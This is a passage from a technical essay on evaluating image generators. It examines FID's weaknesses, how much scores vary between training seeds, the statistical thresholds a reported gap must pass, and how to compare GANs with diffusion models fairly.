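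A second experiment tested whether FID gets worse as images get worse. Chen took features of real CIFAR-10 photographs, 200 per set, and altered one set mildly or severely in eight ways. The table gives the percentage of 100 pairs in which each metric rated the severe change at least as bad as the mild one. Guessing would give about 50%. ZID is a metric that the paper proposes.

| Change to the features | FID | KID | ZID |
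|---|---|---|---|
| Linear dependence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Features unlike any real image's | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted average | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Separate clusters | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Skewness | 50 | 61 | 100 |
| Nonlinear dependence | 45 | 61 | 92 |
| Loss of diversity | 27 | 64 | 100 |

FID performs close to chance at detecting changes in nonlinear dependence, skewness, tails and clusters. In these tests, Chen restored the original mean and covariance after making each change, so FID would not detect it with any number of images.

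The 27% for loss of diversity probably has a different cause. Less varied features reduce the finite-sample bias, and with only 200 images this reduction can outweigh the real increase in distance. Larger samples seem to help. With 2,500 images per set, FID was still slightly better for features with 10% less spread, at 19.43 against 19.50 for unaltered ones, but in the truncation experiment with 5,000 faces, it got steadily worse as diversity fell.

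ZID combines six statistics based on how similar the images within each set are to one another. It also tests whether the difference between the sets could be due to chance, and it can indicate whether the generated images vary too little or too much. Papers that report ZID still need a shared procedure, because its scores are comparable only when the sample size, features, real images and image preparation are the same. With Inception features, ZID would presumably also depend on the ImageNet classes, as those features do.

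Chen designed both ZID and the tests, and ZID's advantage over FID is clearest on artificial changes. On the truncated StyleGAN2 faces, FID, KID and ZID all gave the same order. The case of Projected FastGAN is therefore a more realistic warning than the noise images for someone comparing two serious GANs.

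## How large must a gap be before it is more than luck?

Two GANs can share their architecture, data, tuning budget and scoring procedure and still get different FIDs because of randomness in training. Training starts from random weights, takes the images in random order and feeds the generator random inputs. If researchers train the same method twice with different random seeds, one run will score better, and if a table listed the two runs under different names, one would look like a better method. A gap between two single runs is evidence for a method only if it is large compared with the gaps that seeds alone produce.

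### Training seeds and sampling seeds

A training seed fixes the random numbers used in one training run, and a sampling seed fixes the inputs used to generate one set of images. Generating new images from a trained network takes little compute, so some papers report error bars that include variation from sampling but not from training.

*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an FID of 7.62 ± 0.02 for BigGAN on ImageNet and 6.80 ± 0.02 with its method of altering the training images. The ±0.02 is the standard deviation over three evaluations of each method's best snapshot. Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN from eight sets of starting weights and got an FID of 8.73 ± 0.45, a spread more than twenty times as large. If both methods vary this much between training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation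 of about 0.64, and the gap of 0.82 is only 1.3 times that. The result on the full data is therefore far less certain than the ±0.02 suggests. The alterations probably do help, though, because they lowered the FID from 25.37 to 13.28 with a quarter of the training data.

### The FID Lottery

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured both kinds of variation on several hundred SiT networks, which generate ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels. These are flow-matching models, not GANs. They have no discriminator and learn to gradually turn random noise into an image.

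The main experiment used 25 networks of the second-smallest size, SiT-B, trained with different seeds, and drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each. The 250 FIDs have a mean of 34.74 and range from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation of the 25 network averages is 0.438, while the standard deviation of the ten scores from a single network is 0.137 on average. Retraining therefore changes the FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. Because variances add and standard deviations do not, sampling accounts for only about 9% of the variance of a single score. Even unlimited sampling from one network would reduce the standard deviation of its score only from 0.46 to 0.44.

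Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time:

| What differs between training runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise in the training loss | 0.336 | 77% |
| Starting weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the images | 0.221 | 51% |
| Only rounding effects in the hardware | 0.047 | 11% |

The flow-matching loss adds fresh random noise at every training step. The closest equivalent in a GAN is the random input $z$ that the generator receives at every step. With about 25 runs per row, each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly 14%, so the larger standard deviation for training noise than for starting weights could be luck.

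The shares add up to more than 100%, even after squaring them to get shares of the variance (59%, 45% and 25%). An interaction between the sources would explain the excess, since it counts toward each source involved. In another experiment that supports this, Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 choices of image order and noise. The starting weights with the best average came first in only five of the 15 cases, so no set was reliably the best.

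Larger networks and longer training did not reduce the variation in FID between training runs, relative to the mean. Across four network sizes and 19 checkpoints from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation between runs was mostly 1% to 2% of the mean FID. It ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. At 2 million steps, this percentage was 0.74% for the smallest networks and 1.42% for the largest.

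Tuning the guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the requested class on the image, reduced the spread. Dufour and colleagues searched for the best guidance for each of the 250 pairs of training and sampling seeds, using about 14 FID evaluations per pair. The mean FID fell to 7.42, and the relative spread between training runs fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. But tuning also changed how the networks ranked. The rank correlation between scores before and after tuning was 0.73, and eight of the 25 networks moved by at least five places, so a training run that looks lucky at one guidance setting may look ordinary at another.

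A lucky seed can also make a method seem to train faster. Among the largest networks, the luckiest run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. For the two smallest sizes, the luckiest run was 1.25 times as fast as the unluckiest. These runs are the extremes of about 20 to 25, so two runs picked at random would usually differ by less. But an author who tried that many seeds and reported only the best could claim to have halved the training time without changing the method.

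### GANs seem to vary more

Dufour and colleagues call their 1.3% a calibration target for one kind of model, not a universal constant. For GANs, the evidence comes from papers that happen to report repeated training runs. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), for example, Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained each version of StyleGAN2 five times on CIFAR-10. The last column of this table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

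| GAN and data | Source | Runs | FID | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | Lucic and colleagues | 50 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 1.6% |
| NS GAN, CIFAR-10 | Lucic and colleagues | 50 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 3.2% |
| LSGAN, CIFAR-10 | Lucic and colleagues | 50 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 55% |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | Brock and colleagues | 8 | 8.73 ± 0.45 | 5.2% |
| Narrower BigGAN, ImageNet | Brock and colleagues | 8 | 10.48 ± 0.10 | 1.0% |
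| SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* | 3 | 21.81 ± 0.73 | 3.3% |
| StyleGAN2, CIFAR-10 | Karras and colleagues | 5 | 6.96 ± 0.41 | 5.9% |
| StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation and tuning, CIFAR-10 | Karras and colleagues | 5 | 2.42 ± 0.04 | 1.7% |

Only the narrower BigGAN varies by less than 1.3%. The full results of Lucic and colleagues cover 28 combinations of GAN and data set. Even after they excluded outliers, the relative spreads range from 1.6% to 55%, with a median of 5.7%. They describe changing only the starting weights, so changing the image order as well might have increased the spread.

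Those networks were small and are now old, and the tuned StyleGAN2 comes close to the flow-matching models. A few runs also estimate the spread only roughly. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Still, assuming a spread of 1.3% for an untested GAN is probably overconfident.

### A worked example at an FID of 10

Suppose two methods have FIDs near 10 and a spread of 1.3%, so the standard deviation between training runs is 0.13 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

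$$\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.18$$

If the methods are equally good, the difference will stay within 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.36 points, in 95% of such comparisons. For averages over $n$ runs of each method, the required gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}}$$

which is 0.16 points for five runs each. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the same test in general form. Their appendix also gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$, which would be 0.26 here, but for independent runs it is the variances that add.

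The required gap grows in proportion to the spread. These are the gaps needed at an FID of 10:

| Relative spread | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3% | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that their scores roughly follow a normal distribution, that researchers report every run, and that the spread is known in advance and the same for both methods. Estimating the spread from five runs per method raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.31 and the required gap from 0.16 to 0.19. The 95% applies to a single planned comparison. Researchers who test twenty variants that have no real effect should expect about one to differ from the baseline by more than the threshold.

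The threshold limits false alarms, but the measured gap can fall below it even when the improvement is real. If the true gap is exactly 0.36, single runs will show a gap above the threshold only about half the time.

Dufour and colleagues treat gaps below 1.3% as inconclusive in their abstract, but use a threshold of 2% in their advice to practitioners and 3% to 4% in their section on network size. At an FID of 10, these are 0.13, 0.20, and 0.3 to 0.4 points. Only the last agrees with the calculation above. Two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.13 points in 48% of single-run comparisons and by more than 0.20 in 28%. The two lower thresholds are therefore useful for dismissing small gaps, but a gap slightly above them is still weak evidence. They also provide a formula for the 95% confidence interval of a reported FID, which gives ±0.25 for one run of one method at an FID of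 10. Comparing two methods multiplies this uncertainty by $\sqrt2$, which gives 0.36 again.

The same calculation applies to R3GAN, whose FID fell by 0.69 points, to 11.77, with the relativistic loss. At that level, a gap between single runs must be about 0.44 points to be convincing if the spread is 1.3%, and about 1.0 if it is 3%. The 0.69-point gain passes only the first threshold, and nobody measured the actual spread.

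### Varying every random choice together

Anyone who repeats training runs has to decide which random choices to change each time. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variance from such choices on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis but not image generation. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the randomness of the hyperparameter search.

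It may seem that keeping some choices fixed would make an average more precise. In fact, it can make it less precise. If all $k$ runs share a random choice, such as one order of the images, their scores are correlated, and the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one score and $\rho$ the correlation. With $\rho = 0.2$, the average of five runs has a variance of $0.36\sigma^2$. No number of further runs can bring it below $0.2\sigma^2$, which five independent runs would already achieve.

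In their experiments, averaging many runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs, each with its own hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search. For a GAN, varying everything except the search means changing the starting weights, the image order and the random inputs in every run, which takes no more computation than changing the starting weights alone.

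Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend requiring that method A beat method B at least 75% of the time when each is trained once. In the example with an FID of 10 and a spread of 1.3%, a true gap of 0.12 points meets this standard, but detecting it reliably takes 29 runs of each method. Their simulations also tested comparing single runs, with a decision threshold equal to the typical size of published improvements. This missed about 75% of the advantages that met the standard and wrongly found an advantage in about 10% of the cases where there was none.

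### Using the same seeds for both methods

In a paired comparison, the first run of each method shares one set of seeds, the second run shares another, and so on. The variance of the difference between two paired runs is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two methods' scores. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard deviation in the example falls from 0.18 to 0.13, which is as good as doubling the number of runs.

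Bouthillier and colleagues strongly recommend pairing, but it helps only if seeds that are lucky for one method also tend to be lucky for the other. The flow-matching experiments give some reason to doubt this. When Dufour and colleagues ranked their ten sets of starting weights under different image orders and noise, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36, even though the method stayed the same. Two GANs with different architectures don't even get the same starting weights from the same seed. Pairing the image order is still worth doing because it takes no extra effort. With several pairs, authors can then calculate the correlation between the two methods' scores themselves.

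### The best seed and the best checkpoint

Lucic and colleagues warn that authors often report their best FID, which encourages optimising the random seed. This biases the result in the same way as reporting the best of several tuning trials. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. At a mean FID of 10, that is 0.15 and 0.20 points if the standard deviation is 1.3% of the mean, and 0.58 and 0.77 points if it is 5%.

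Reporting the best of five runs for both methods removes the bias only if their scores vary equally from run to run. Suppose method A has a mean FID of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while method B has a mean of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their best scores out of five will be about 9.88 and 9.62, so B looks better despite its worse mean because its scores vary more.

Researchers can avoid picking the seed with the best results by choosing one before training. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which introduced a form of the loss that R3GAN later used, trained its models with seed 1 to show that the seed had not been picked for its results. However, seed 1 may still happen to suit one of the methods.

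The choice of checkpoint can matter even more than the choice of seed. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) tracked the FID of several GANs during training, using 5,000 generated images each time. DCGAN's FID on celebrity faces changed by up to 15 points from one pass through the data to the next. Comparing the last checkpoint of such a baseline with the best checkpoint of a new method could produce a large gap even if the new method were no better.

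Picking the best checkpoint is legitimate, since anyone who uses the GAN can do the same, but a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of checkpoints and the same selection rule. Part of the winning score is also sampling luck, and scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new images removes it. Karras and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the best FID and the best Inception Score separately, and these were often different checkpoints, so a row of their table can combine scores from two generators.

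### Runs that collapsed

Some training runs fail completely, and researchers have to decide how to report them. When Karras and colleagues trained a version of BigGAN without class labels on face photographs, some results were quite good, but about half the runs failed to converge. StyleGAN2's runs ended with nearly identical FIDs. Averaging only the successful BigGAN runs would hide that a user needs about two attempts on average to get one working generator.

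Dropping failed runs can also distort the comparison of the remaining ones. Suppose method A collapses on some seeds where method B survives with a mediocre score. Dropping the collapsed runs removes those seeds from A's average but leaves B's mediocre scores in its average, which favors A.

Including the failures in the average is not very informative either. Nine runs with an FID of 10 and one with an FID of 200 have a mean of 29, which describes none of them. The median is still 10, so it is more useful, provided it is reported with the number of failed runs.

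Failed runs matter for tuning as well. Dufour and colleagues tested ten learning rates and found that the highest gave the lowest average FID without guidance. But at that rate, three of the ten smallest networks diverged to FIDs above 300, and the curve of average FIDs leaves them out. A researcher who tried each learning rate once could easily have chosen this one without seeing a failure.

Even five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a method fails. If all five succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a method that fails that often has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

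## Can a GAN be compared fairly with a diffusion model?

Researchers can compare a GAN fairly with a diffusion model, but they first have to decide what the comparison is for. To compare two GAN losses, they can train the same networks with each loss for the same number of steps. A GAN and a diffusion model use computation in different places, so making them equal in one respect usually makes them unequal in another, and the choice of what to hold equal can determine which model does better.

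### Size, training cost and sampling cost

A diffusion model has one network and no discriminator. In training, the program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing some of the noise at each step.

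A GAN's generator and a diffusion network with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of compute to make an image. The GAN needs one pass, while a diffusion model with 250 sampling steps needs 250, or 500 with a common kind of guidance that runs the network twice per step. Matching their sampling compute would take either a generator that uses far more compute per pass or a diffusion model with very few steps, and fewer steps usually make its images worse.

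A diffusion training step updates one network, but a GAN has to train a discriminator as well as a generator, and the generator's gradient has to pass through the discriminator. The discriminator is not needed after training, so it adds to the training compute but not to the size of the finished model.

Processor time takes these differences into account but also depends on how efficient the code is. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, optimised their code for 128-pixel images, raising its training speed from 11.5 to 24.8 images per second on one V100 graphics processor. Training the same model with the original code would have taken more than twice as much processor time.

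### The case for diffusion in 2021

Dhariwal and Nichol wanted to find out why diffusion models still lagged behind GANs on large, varied data sets. They suspected that GANs benefited from years of work on their architectures and from being able to trade variety for quality, as truncation does. They therefore tested changes to the diffusion network, which lowered its FID on ImageNet at 128 pixels by about 3 points, and then added classifier guidance. At each sampling step, guidance shifts the average of the next image by

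$$s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$$

where $p(y|x_t)$ is a classifier's probability for the requested class $y$, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ is a strength that the user chooses. A larger $s$ gives clearer but less varied images.

They compared the resulting model, ADM, with StyleGAN2 and with BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN. Compute is measured in V100-days, the number of days training would take on one V100.

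| Data | GAN | GAN compute | GAN FID | ADM compute | ADM FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses, 256 pixels | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 | 116 | 2.57 |
| Cats, 256 pixels | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 | 92 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 63 | 5.67 |
| | | | | 530 | 3.09 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 126 | 4.93 |
| | | | | 359 | 3.94 |
| | | | | 962 | 4.59 |
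| ImageNet, 512 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 256–512 | 8.43 | 198 | 7.59 |
| | | | | 1,914 | 3.85 |

On every data set, some version of ADM beats the GAN without using more training compute, so extra compute can't fully explain ADM's better results. The compute figures for BigGAN-deep are rough, though, because Dhariwal and Nichol converted them from estimates for Google's TPU processors, counting two TPU-days as one V100-day. ADM's lowest ImageNet scores also took more compute than the estimates for training BigGAN-deep, roughly four to eight times as much at 128 and 512 pixels and 1.4 to 2.8 times as much at 256 pixels.

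At 256 pixels, ADM beats BigGAN-deep at equal compute, and reaches its own lowest FID, only with a second diffusion model that enlarges 64-pixel images. The paper's compute table lists this lowest FID as 3.85, but its abstract gives 3.94. A single guided model had an FID of 7.95 after 500,000 steps. At the training speed implied by the paper's other figures, that run took about 277 V100-days including the classifier. This is more compute than the upper estimate for BigGAN-deep, and the FID was worse.

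Dhariwal and Nichol kept the scoring consistent by using one program, with the entire training set as the reference, and recomputing other models' scores wherever the models or their samples were public. The models they compared still differed in architecture, guidance and the compute needed for sampling.

Guidance makes a large difference on ImageNet. Without it, ADM's FID is 10.94 at 256 pixels and 23.24 at 512 pixels, well behind BigGAN-deep. Allowing guidance is reasonable because BigGAN-deep also uses class labels and can use truncation for the same purpose. The results on horses and cats don't depend on guidance, but ADM took 1,000 passes per image to produce them. With only 25 passes, guided ADM scored 5.98 against BigGAN-deep's 6.02 at 128 pixels, 5.44 against 6.95 at 256, and 8.41 against 8.43 at 512. The scores at 128 and 512 pixels are practically ties, and the GAN still needs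 only one pass.

The result also depends on the metric. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep has higher precision than ADM (0.87 against 0.82) but much lower recall (0.28 against 0.52). ADM therefore covers more of the variety in the data, but a slightly smaller share of its images resemble real ones.

The paper gives good evidence that a complete diffusion system could beat leading GANs of the time with similar training compute. It doesn't show whether denoising trains a network better than a GAN loss does, because it doesn't include a GAN that uses ADM's network. The R3GAN ablation shows how much a newer network can improve a GAN.

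### One network trained both ways

In *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of experiment for super-resolution, the task of enlarging an image and filling in the missing detail. They had noticed that diffusion papers usually compare their models with Real-ESRGAN, a GAN whose generator has only 17 million parameters.

The GAN and the diffusion model used nearly the same network, modelled on the part of the Imagen diffusion system that enlarges images from 256 to 1,024 pixels. The diffusion model has a few extra weights for the noisy image and the time step. Both trained on the same 17 million photographs, using small crops and a batch size of 512.

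The GAN first learned to minimise the L1 loss, the average absolute difference from the correct image. The second stage of training added the non-saturating loss and a discriminator with spectral normalisation. The diffusion model learned to predict noise, with the small image as an additional input, and used 13 sampling steps. Each method had its own learning rate.

Kuznedelev and colleagues stopped training when human raters had seen no improvement in three successive comparisons between checkpoints, rather than after a fixed number of steps. They then tested both models on 244 images, once with the images only shrunk and once with them also damaged by a program that imitates real-world defects. For the damaged images, they trained separate versions of both models on inputs with the same kinds of damage.

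| | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the finished model | 614 million | 631 million |
| Training time on 16 processors | about three days | about a month |
| Time per image | 0.24 seconds | 3.20 seconds |
| Shrunk images: PSNR (higher is better) | 26.01 | 26.66 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| Human win rate | 91.0% | 9.0% |
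| Damaged images: PSNR | 22.46 | 22.39 |
| SSIM | 0.607 | 0.518 |
| LPIPS | 0.427 | 0.502 |
| Human win rate | 66.0% | 34.0% |

PSNR measures pixel error, SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS compares features from a pretrained network. The win rate counts a draw as half a win. Kuznedelev and colleagues also report CLIP-IQA, which rates an image without comparing it to a reference image, but they give three different values for the same GAN on the shrunk images (0.826, 0.806 and 0.706). The diffusion model's 0.719 is better than the lowest of these and worse than the other two, so this score is best ignored.

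The human comparisons with Real-ESRGAN show how much an undersized baseline can mislead. On shrunk images, the diffusion model had a win rate of 85.2% against Real-ESRGAN, which a typical paper might have presented as evidence that diffusion models are better than GANs. But the same diffusion model's win rate was 9.0% against a GAN of its own size.

The abstract says the "computational budget" was matched, but according to an appendix, the GAN trained for three days and the diffusion model for about a month on the same hardware. The longer training and the choice of a network from a diffusion system both favour the diffusion model, so neither can explain why the GAN won.

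Two other details make the 91% less impressive. The instructions to raters listed colour distortion as the most important criterion, and Kuznedelev and colleagues found that their diffusion model tends to produce pale, dim images, so some of the GAN's lead may come from one flaw that better training or sampling might fix. The stopping rule could also have missed several small improvements in a row, because with about 240 images, a new checkpoint needed a win rate of roughly 57% before the difference counted as significant.

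### Equal training steps favour the GAN

The GAN's scores hardly changed after 40,000 steps of adversarial training, while the diffusion model needed 620,000 steps in total. After 140,000 steps, the diffusion model's PSNR was 22.89, far below the GAN's 26.00, but it reached 26.66 by the end of training. If Kuznedelev and colleagues had trained both models for the same number of steps, the GAN would have scored better on PSNR as well.

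In *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task*, Kopeć, Kozłowski and colleagues (2025) trained seven super-resolution models on ImageNet for the same 330,000 steps, with a batch size of 8. The diffusion models shared a network of 50 million parameters, while the GANs kept their original architectures. On the ImageNet test images, Real-ESRGAN had an LPIPS of 0.212 and its predecessor, ESRGAN, had 0.232. SR3, the best pure diffusion model, had 0.352.

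Kopeć and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions put diffusion at a disadvantage, since diffusion models usually need more parameters and learn more slowly. They trained each model on about 2.6 million crops or images, counting repeats, whereas Kuznedelev and colleagues trained their diffusion model on about 317 million. LPIPS may also favour the GANs, because super-resolution GANs often train with a loss that, like LPIPS, compares features from a pretrained network. The experiment is useful to someone with a small training budget, but it is weak evidence of how good diffusion models can become.

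### From enlarging images to generating them

The result of Kuznedelev and colleagues applies only partly to generation from noise. In super-resolution, the small input image fixes the layout, the objects and most of the colours. Each training input also has a correct output, so the generator can learn most of the task from the L1 loss before adversarial training begins. A GAN that starts from noise has no correct output for each input and has to learn the whole variety of the data.

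Mode collapse, the classic weakness of GANs, also matters less in this test. Each model produced one output per image, so a GAN was not penalized if it could generate only one version of the missing detail. Kuznedelev and colleagues suspect that mode collapse could become a problem when users need varied outputs, but they did not test this.

Their results on damaged images are consistent with this. Damage removes information, so the model has to fill in more detail, and the GAN's win rate against the matched diffusion model fell from 91% to 66%. It also fell against two systems built on pretrained text-to-image diffusion models, from 62.7% to 30.0% against SUPIR and from 69.0% to 30.6% against DiffBIR. These last two comparisons are only suggestive, because both systems are larger than the GAN and were trained differently. The study is strong evidence that GANs can still compete in super-resolution,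 but only weak evidence about how they compare when generating images from scratch.

### What three studies from 2026 held equal

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) compares a newly trained GAN, called GAT, with published diffusion and flow models. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (Jun, Ko and Kang, 2026) examine the narrower question of whether a GAN-style loss improves a diffusion model.

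| Study | Equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Hyun and colleagues | data set, image size, number of images scored, roughly the generator's size | loss, network, discriminator, training length, passes per image |
| Lin and colleagues | starting model, training images, training steps, sampler, scoring | adversarial loss, discriminator, number of settings tried |
| Jun and colleagues | starting model, training images, training steps, batch size | adversarial loss, discriminator, possibly the learning rate |

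GAT uses transformers, the type of network behind many recent diffusion models, for both its generator and its discriminator. Like many of those models, it generates a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Its loss is R3GAN's relativistic loss with an approximation of the two penalties. These are its results on ImageNet at 256 pixels, next to some of the published scores that Hyun and colleagues list:

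| Model | Parameters | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 602 million | 1 | 2.18 |
| MeanFlow | 676 million | 1 | 3.43 |
| DiT | 675 million | 500 | 2.27 |
| SiT | 675 million | 500 | 2.06 |
| SiT with feature alignment | 675 million | 500 | 1.42 |
| LightningDiT | 675 million | 500 | 1.35 |

The GAN can be compared fairly with diffusion and flow models with or without a limit on sampling compute, but the results differ. With one pass per image, the GAN is clearly ahead of MeanFlow, a flow model designed for fast sampling. If sampling compute doesn't matter, the best diffusion and flow models are clearly ahead of the GAN.

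GAT reached its score after 60 passes through the training data, and MeanFlow took 240. This fourfold difference doesn't measure the difference in training compute, because every GAN step also trains a discriminator. The table's parameter counts also exclude the discriminator, which is a serious omission because Hyun and colleagues found that enlarging the discriminator improved the FID more than enlarging the generator.

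GAT also trains its discriminator to match features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and this substantially improved its FID. Some of GAT's lead over MeanFlow may come from this feature matching. Among the slower models, SiT with feature alignment is a fairer comparison for GAT than plain SiT.

In the same paper, Hyun and colleagues list ADM with two network passes per sampling step, as if it used guidance, but the FID they copied, 10.94, is the one Dhariwal and Nichol reported without guidance. The guided model scored 4.59.

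### Adding an adversarial loss to a diffusion model

Lin and colleagues started with DeCo, a diffusion model that generates pixels directly. They trained it for another 30,000 steps on about 60,000 images with captions, once with its original loss alone, as a control, and once with an adversarial loss added. The adversarial loss lowered the FID from 33.27 to 28.59 and raised recall from 0.361 to 0.406, so the images improved without becoming less varied. Sharpening the control model's images until their fine detail matched lowered the FID only to 32.3.

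Most of the gain depends on using a pretrained discriminator. With discriminators trained from scratch, the FID stayed between 32.51 and 33.50, almost the same as without any adversarial loss. Discriminators built on frozen pretrained networks such as DINOv2 lowered it to between 28.59 and 31.99. Lin and colleagues tried 16 adversarial settings on DeCo but report only one control, so the best score, 28.59, benefits from selection. But all 13 settings with a pretrained discriminator beat the control, which selection alone is unlikely to explain.

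The evidence from their second pixel model, PixelGen, is weaker. Its FID fell only from 33.94 to 33.20, and the adversarial loss replaced a perceptual loss (which compares pretrained features) instead of being added to the existing losses. Adding a perceptual loss to DeCo had made its FID worse, so removing the one in PixelGen may account for some of the improvement.

The same approach did not work well on two latent diffusion models, which, like GAT, generate compressed images. On PixArt, the FID got worse, rising from 33.70 to 35.08 with one discriminator and to 34.25 with another. On SANA, the best result was a small improvement from 36.58 to 36.24. Lin and colleagues attribute these weak results partly to the frozen decoder. They found that changes to PixArt's compressed images had 3.5 to 11 times less effect on fine detail in the final picture than equally large changes to pixels.

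Jun and colleagues got the opposite result on latent models. Their discriminator decodes a compressed image $z$, encodes it again and measures how much it has changed:

$$D(z) = \tfrac1d\,\lVert z - \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(z))\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the number of values in $z$. The discriminator learns to make this error small for real images and large for generated ones, and the diffusion model learns to keep it small. A further term compares features inside the encoder and the decoder. With this loss, the FID of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 13.79 to 9.42, and that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 7.983 to 6.732.

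The frozen decoder alone can't explain why the two studies disagree, because Jun and colleagues also use the original decoder to generate their final images. The studies used different diffusion models and discriminators, and Jun and colleagues trained for 2 million steps. The design of the discriminator seems to matter a great deal. In Jun and colleagues' ablation, the reconstruction error alone gave an FID of 12.11, and adding the feature term lowered it to 9.42.

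It is also unclear how well Jun and colleagues matched their runs. They report 2 million steps and 17 days of training for Stable Diffusion 2.1 both with and without the new loss, even though the new loss needs extra passes through a decoder and an encoder. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they write that they reduced the learning rate to 0.00005 for their method, but then give 0.0001 for both runs. If only the adversarial run used the lower rate, that could explain part of the 1.25-point gain.

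These experiments are more closely matched than any comparison of GAT with DiT, but they can't show which family is better. They do show that an adversarial loss can improve some diffusion models, so researchers can combine the two approaches.

### The same score can favour one family

A score can favour a GAN or a diffusion model even when the same program computes it for both. Different families of model optimise different things, and a model that optimises something close to the metric has an advantage.

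PSNR can be higher for images that people like less. If a missing pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is grey, so PSNR rewards blur. The super-resolution network of Kuznedelev and colleagues had a PSNR of 28.48 after 40,000 steps with the L1 loss alone. The finished GAN scored only 26.01, yet raters preferred a model with adversarial training in about 95% of cases. Their diffusion model had better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS with 6 sampling steps than with 13, but raters preferred the 13-step version in 47.9% of comparisons and the 6-step version in 19.2%.

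Scores that need no reference image can fail in the opposite direction. On one such score, TOPIQ, Lin and colleagues report 0.711 for DeCo and 0.768 with the adversarial loss. Real photographs scored 0.57, so a higher TOPIQ doesn't mean an image is more like a photograph.

FID's bias towards ImageNet features can help StyleGAN-XL, whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet. Hyun and colleagues scored it with ordinary FID and with CLIP-FID, which uses features from CLIP instead:

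| Model | FID | CLIP-FID |
|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | 3.41 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| GAT, 40 passes through the data | 2.96 | 2.21 |
| GAT, 60 passes through the data | 2.18 | 1.86 |

StyleGAN-XL's score is 33% lower than MeanFlow's on FID but only 17% lower on CLIP-FID, so FID makes the GAN's lead over the flow model look larger. Switching from FID to CLIP-FID also reverses the order of StyleGAN-XL and the shorter-trained GAT. CLIP-FID may be biased too, since GAT's discriminator learned from DINOv2 and the table doesn't show whether that also helps with CLIP features.

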